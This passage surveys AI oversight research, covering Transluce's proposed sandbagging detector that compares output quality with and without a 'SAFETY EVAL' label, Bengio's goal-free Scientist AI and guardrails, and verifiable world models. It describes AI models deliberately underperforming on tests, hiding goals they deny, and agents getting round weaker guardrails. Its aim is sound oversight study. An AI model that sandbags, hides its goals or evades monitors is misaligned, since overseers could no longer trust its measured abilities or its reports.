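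In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on facts that were on record but that the model was bad at reporting: the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's writer. They asked for each fact in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This is good evidence that decoding can bring out knowledge a model doesn't report. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, could report these facts far better from the text alone, so the same test would reveal little about that model.

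They also rewarded the describing model for true claims about the text and penalised false ones. A little of this training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but too much made the descriptions vague. It is unknown whether this training also improves claims about the model's thinking. When the training rewarded only reconstruction, the descriptions eventually became less useful for identifying a book's period, even as reconstruction kept improving.

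### Turning a question into a program

*Foundation Models for Oversight*, a July 2026 proposal from the research lab Transluce, proposes translating each question about a model into a program that experiments on the model and prints results, rather than asking what the model believes. Anyone who doubts an answer can run the program again.

Its main example is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The program works as follows:

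1. It takes a description of a type of task, such as "moderate-difficulty coding tasks".
2. A language model writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
3. The model under study does each task twice, once with the words "SAFETY EVAL" at the top and once without them.
4. Another language model rates the technical skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
5. The program subtracts the average rating with the label from the average without it, and prints whether the gap is more than 1.5.

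If the replies average 7.9 without the label and 6.1 with it, the gap is 1.8 and the program prints "True". The question "When does the model sandbag?" becomes "For which task descriptions does this program print True?" Transluce wants to train an assistant to propose such descriptions. It would learn from about 100,000 programs, many adapted from experiments in research papers, each run on about 10,000 inputs. The assistant would be given the code and some of the printed results, and would have to predict the rest.

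Transluce argues that the training data can never be "wrong", because the results come from running the code. That is true of what the program prints, but the program may not measure what the question is about. The words "SAFETY EVAL" might make a model more cautious or brief, which the judge could mistake for less skill. A second label of the same length that doesn't mention testing would help separate these explanations, but the example doesn't include one. A model that recognises tests without a label might do badly in both conditions, and then the gap would be close to zero.

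Searching through many descriptions also produces false alarms. Suppose a model never sandbags, and the difference between its two ratings on a task varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average over 20 tasks then has a standard deviation of 3/√20, or about 0.67, and exceeds 1.5 about 1.3% of the time. An assistant that tried 1,000 descriptions would find about 13 apparent cases of sandbagging. Running the program again on new tasks would eliminate nearly all of them.

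All of this is a plan, with no reported results. Transluce intends to start with single tasks and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and to expand only if performance improves as predicted. Its central hypothesis is that a program of this kind can express every well-defined question about a model. It supports this with a handful of worked examples, including a hidden goal that the model denies when asked and a chain of thought that has no effect on the answer.

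The programs also act only on the model, so they can't settle whether the diamond is in the vault. But engineers could use them to help test a reporter. A program could give the predictor pairs of scenes with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, and print whether the reporter's answers differ. This would expose a reporter that imitates someone watching the footage, but not one that imitates the engineers, who know what happened in every scene they built.

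## Should the world model be built separately from the agent?

A reporter has to extract claims from a system that engineers built for another purpose. Some researchers would rather build a system that mainly produces claims about the world, and leave the choice of actions to people or separate software. They expect that a system won't learn to slant its answers if training never rewards it for the effects of those answers.

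### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI. One part, the world model, proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, estimates how likely a claim is by averaging over those theories. A theory counts for more if it is short and fits the data well:

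weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

Suppose the car at the junction is considering whether to pass the cyclist. If he is waiting for the light, the chance of hitting him is 0.1%. If he is about to turn across the lane, it is 30%. If both theories fit the data equally well but the second takes three more bits to state, it gets an eighth of the first one's weight, and the weighted average chance of a collision is about 3.4%. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would then stop the car from passing, whereas the same guardrail using only the likelier theory would allow it.

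Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world to be a dangerous agent. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could output only probabilities. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. An Explainer proposes relevant statements, and a Predictor assigns probabilities to them and to the claim in question. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, decides whether to release the answer.

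Before training, a step called contextualization would turn most texts into records of who said what. "The bridge is safe" would become "this newspaper wrote on this date that the bridge is safe", which is true even if the bridge is unsafe. The bridge's safety would become a separate statement, which the Explainer must include as a possible cause of the report. This is meant to teach the Predictor what is true instead of what people tend to write.

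The Scientist AI is still a design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm and leaves experiments to future work. Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero's *Research* page summarises an experiment on existing language models rather than a Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed the models' activations at one sentence of a text, and the models easily identified the sentence.

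The project now has far more resources. According to LawZero (2026), NVIDIA donated computing resources in July for training and evaluating the core components. In September, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

### Guarantees that hold inside a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification of what must or must not happen, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a limit on the probability of harm, or a result that holds as computing power grows without bound.

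At the junction, the world model might allow the cyclist to roll back at up to 1 m/s for up to 1.5 seconds. The specification might require the car to stay at least 0.5 m away from him. If the car stops 2 m behind him, the smallest possible gap is

2 m − 1 m/s × 1.5 s = 0.5 m

The verifier can therefore prove that this stop is safe. The proof doesn't depend on how likely he is to roll back, because the model deliberately allows for more movement than engineers expect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for only as much detail as the specification and the setting require, so the model doesn't have to describe everything on the street.

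But the proof says nothing about a cyclist who rolls back faster than the model allows. In general,

P(harm) ≤ P(harm and the model holds) + P(the model fails)

If the verifier limits the first term to one in a million, but the model fails at one junction in 10,000, the total limit is about one in 10,000. A better proof would barely lower that total. Engineers have to improve the model or learn how often it fails, and both require observations of real streets.

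*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn and verify their world models as they act, so it doesn't call for a strict separation of world model and agent. It cites progress on separate pieces, such as learned models with a measurable error and methods that guarantee safe improvements to a policy. In February 2026, however, verifiable world models learned from experience were still a goal for the next generation of agents.

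In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't establish that a system is safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, memory, evaluation of plans, control or later updates. Researchers still need measurements that connect a world model's behaviour to the safety of the whole system in use.

### Would a readable world model be enough?

The forum post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes a more ambitious argument. It supposes that engineers can read and edit everything an advanced AI knows about the world but cannot interpret its plans and values. The post argues that this would be enough to align the AI, because a central difficulty is defining goals in terms of what people care about instead of what sensors record. In the vault example, engineers could find the AI's concept of the diamond and use it to define the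 AI's goal, so a picture of the diamond would no longer satisfy that goal.

They could then retrain the AI towards this goal, or discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on top. But stating the right goal doesn't ensure that training produces a policy that pursues it. A policy can behave well throughout training while pursuing a different goal, if both goals happen to lead to the same actions. To avoid this, the post proposes writing a search program by hand that uses the world model to find good plans, so that there is no learned policy to go wrong. Someone would still have to choose the goal, and the post concedes that human values may be too incoherent to correspond to one concept.

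The post gives two reasons for expecting world models to be readable. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world's structure leads different minds to similar concepts. The other is that many parts of an AI must use the same knowledge, which should favour a consistent format. The post also gives a counterexample, in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model put the tower in Rome when asked about the tower, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. The post suggests that a unified world model may appear only in more capable systems, or that existing systems may have one that researchers haven't found yet.

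*Research Agenda*, a 2025 forum post on standalone world models, proposes building a world model without an agent by compressing a large, varied dataset into the shortest possible description, measured in a language people can read, such as Python. According to the post, the result should resemble a well-organised textbook, because good compression states a repeated pattern once and refers back to it. A neural network would be a long description, because every parameter would add to the length.

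One objection is that advanced world models are inevitably messy. The post replies that people can already reason through their own world models by breaking complicated things into simpler parts. But people can also recognise a friend's face without being able to write down how they do it, which weakens this reply. The post concedes in a footnote that parts of human knowledge may be accessible only through intuition, but it still predicts that the result will be fully understandable.

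Another objection is that decades of work on symbolic AI produced few systems that learn well. The post answers that only the finished product must be symbolic, and that the process of finding it could use any method, including neural networks. That process doesn't exist yet, and the post identifies three problems. It describes the theory for learning high-level concepts from low-level data as well developed, but it has no formal account of how to recognise a familiar concept in a new form, and only preliminary ideas for sorting raw data into useful examples. Short programs can also be very hard to read, though the post expresses hope that practical adjustments will fix this.

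### The world model inside a capable agent

An agent trained only to achieve goals may already contain a world model. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove this for agents that can pursue a wide enough range of goals. Their goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, such as "reach the engineer, then alert her", and alternatives between such sequences. They assume that for every such goal

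P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. They show that the agent's choices then determine an estimate of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For small δ and large *n*, the estimate's error is at most of the order of

δ/√*n* + 1/*n*

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and infer from its choice which one it is more likely to achieve. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a wet cup 30% of the time. Researchers could offer the robot a choice between "succeed at most *k* times in 100 attempts" and "succeed more than *k* times", with a different first action for each. A perfect agent would switch from the second goal to the first when *k* rises from 29 to 30, so researchers could infer that the success rate is about 30% without looking inside the robot.

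The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent observes them completely, that the probabilities of moving between them are fixed, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A street doesn't meet any of these conditions exactly, since a van can hide a child and a crash can't be undone. The proof also requires the agent to do reasonably well at every goal, which is demanding. Richens and colleagues relaxed this requirement in experiments by testing agents that did well on average but failed badly at some goals. The world models recovered from these agents still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

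The theorem doesn't show that the world model is readable or stored in a separate part of the agent. The recovered model is a table of probabilities for states that the researchers have already defined, so it can't supply concepts they lack. It may also miss rare events, because an agent that sometimes fails can have a large relative error on a very unlikely transition, such as a child stepping out from behind a van. Richens and colleagues also prove that no method can recover anything about these probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results.

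The result weakens the argument that a separate world model is unnecessary because a capable agent could avoid learning how the world works. It doesn't show that a separate model would be as good as the one inside the agent, or that anyone could understand it.

### Can the world be put into statements people understand?

Scientist AI favours short theories, which Bengio and colleagues expect to resemble the theories of human science. The estimates based on those theories would be less transparent. A physicist can explain how water flows but not how she judges where a splash will land. Likewise, a reviewer could read the theory that the cyclist is about to turn but couldn't follow every calculation that produced the 3.4%. She could ask for more detailed explanations, though each new answer would come from the same network.

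Some tasks, such as recognising a cyclist in an image, may have no short theory. The world model could then include a specialised neural network as a last resort, and its readable part would specify only when to use that network.

The Explainer writes in ordinary language, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts as a concept bottleneck is, but it can still fail to propose the fact that matters. The statement "the bridge is safe" may also lose its intended meaning. The Predictor could learn to treat it as "experts would call the bridge safe", which is the reporter problem again.

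Bengio and colleagues reply that measurements and proofs can directly check some factual statements, and that the bridge's condition explains many reports at once. Training would also penalise probabilities that contradict one another. They treat the expected effect as an assumption to test, and accept that knowledge the model can't put into words might remain hidden.

### Does a predictor stay free of goals?

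The Predictor's training would use a fixed dataset, and nobody would choose between versions by the effects of their published answers. This removes the usual reason for a model to learn to influence events, but a dangerous Predictor could still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit that probability with

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

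They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and a harmful plan needs it to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors could easily have a common cause. If 1% of Predictors underestimated the harm in every friendly-sounding reply, and the dangerous replies all sounded friendly, *R* would be at least 1%. Nobody can compute *R* or *C* directly. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors at a given level of loss. Finding many would disprove a small *R*, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

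Small permitted risks can also accumulate. If the guardrail allows each answer to raise the odds of harm by up to 5%, and the effects multiply, 100 answers could raise the odds about 130-fold. The safety argument therefore depends on the assumption that the combined risk from even an ideal Predictor's answers stays within an acceptable limit.

A predictor without goals can still become part of an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what someone pursuing a certain goal would do, act on the answer and report the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that another copy of Scientist AI check each answer for danger. They also think laws and other social measures are necessary, because a person who wanted an agent could remove the check.

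### When a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if people expect it to survive, but a 95% chance if a trusted system predicts that it will probably fail, because customers would withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so an accurate predictor could do great harm just by publishing 95%.

Publishing a forecast can also make it inaccurate. If a navigation service gives a 90% chance of a traffic jam on a bridge, drivers may avoid the bridge and reduce the chance to 10%. If it gives 10%, they may all use the bridge and cause the jam.

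In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. For the bridge, the system would output 90%, which is correct if nobody sees it but wrong once drivers do. The 2026 design instead predicts the effect of publishing each possible answer and looks for one that would still be accurate after publication. If there are several, the scaffold chooses by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. Under that rule, it would publish 5% for the bank. If there are none, it looks for the answer with the smallest error. For example, if drivers avoid the bridge whenever the published chance is 50% or more, the best answer is 50%, which is still 40 percentage points too high.

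The rule for choosing between the bank's two forecasts is a decision about what should happen. The design still requires that decision but moves it into code that people can inspect.

Engineers can also find a guardrail's mistakes more easily when it wrongly allows an action than when it wrongly blocks one, because they can't observe what the blocked action would have done.

### Can a separate model keep up?

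Bengio and colleagues argue that learning how the world works can take much less data than learning to answer questions about it directly. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, and a program can use them to generate as many practice games as its computing power allows. The most successful Go programs learned from such games and became better than any human player.

But Go has exact rules, and systems that must first learn their world model have generally been less successful. A planner can also exploit errors in a learned model by finding plans that work only in the model. Considering several theories at once should reduce this risk, because a plan that depends on one mistaken theory would look worse under the others. Proposed methods for considering several theories have been tried only on short theories in narrow fields, far below the scale of leading AI systems.

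Another concern is that useful systems have to search for information, run experiments and adapt to the results. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold do this and pass the results to the Predictor. They would not train the Predictor on the consequences of its own use, since that could teach it to influence events. This rules out a powerful training method. In the household tasks described earlier, a language model trained only to predict outcomes did far worse than one also rewarded for completing tasks. But the prediction-only model had to act by itself, and a scaffold that searches over predictions might need less reward training.

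Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable intellectually as the agent it checks, even if it can't act as well, or the agent could get round it. The guardrail would therefore have to keep improving as agents do. Because the full system may not be ready in time, their short-term plan is to make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing leading model. Such a model has already been trained to imitate people and, usually, to earn rewards, the two kinds of training the full design is meant to replace.
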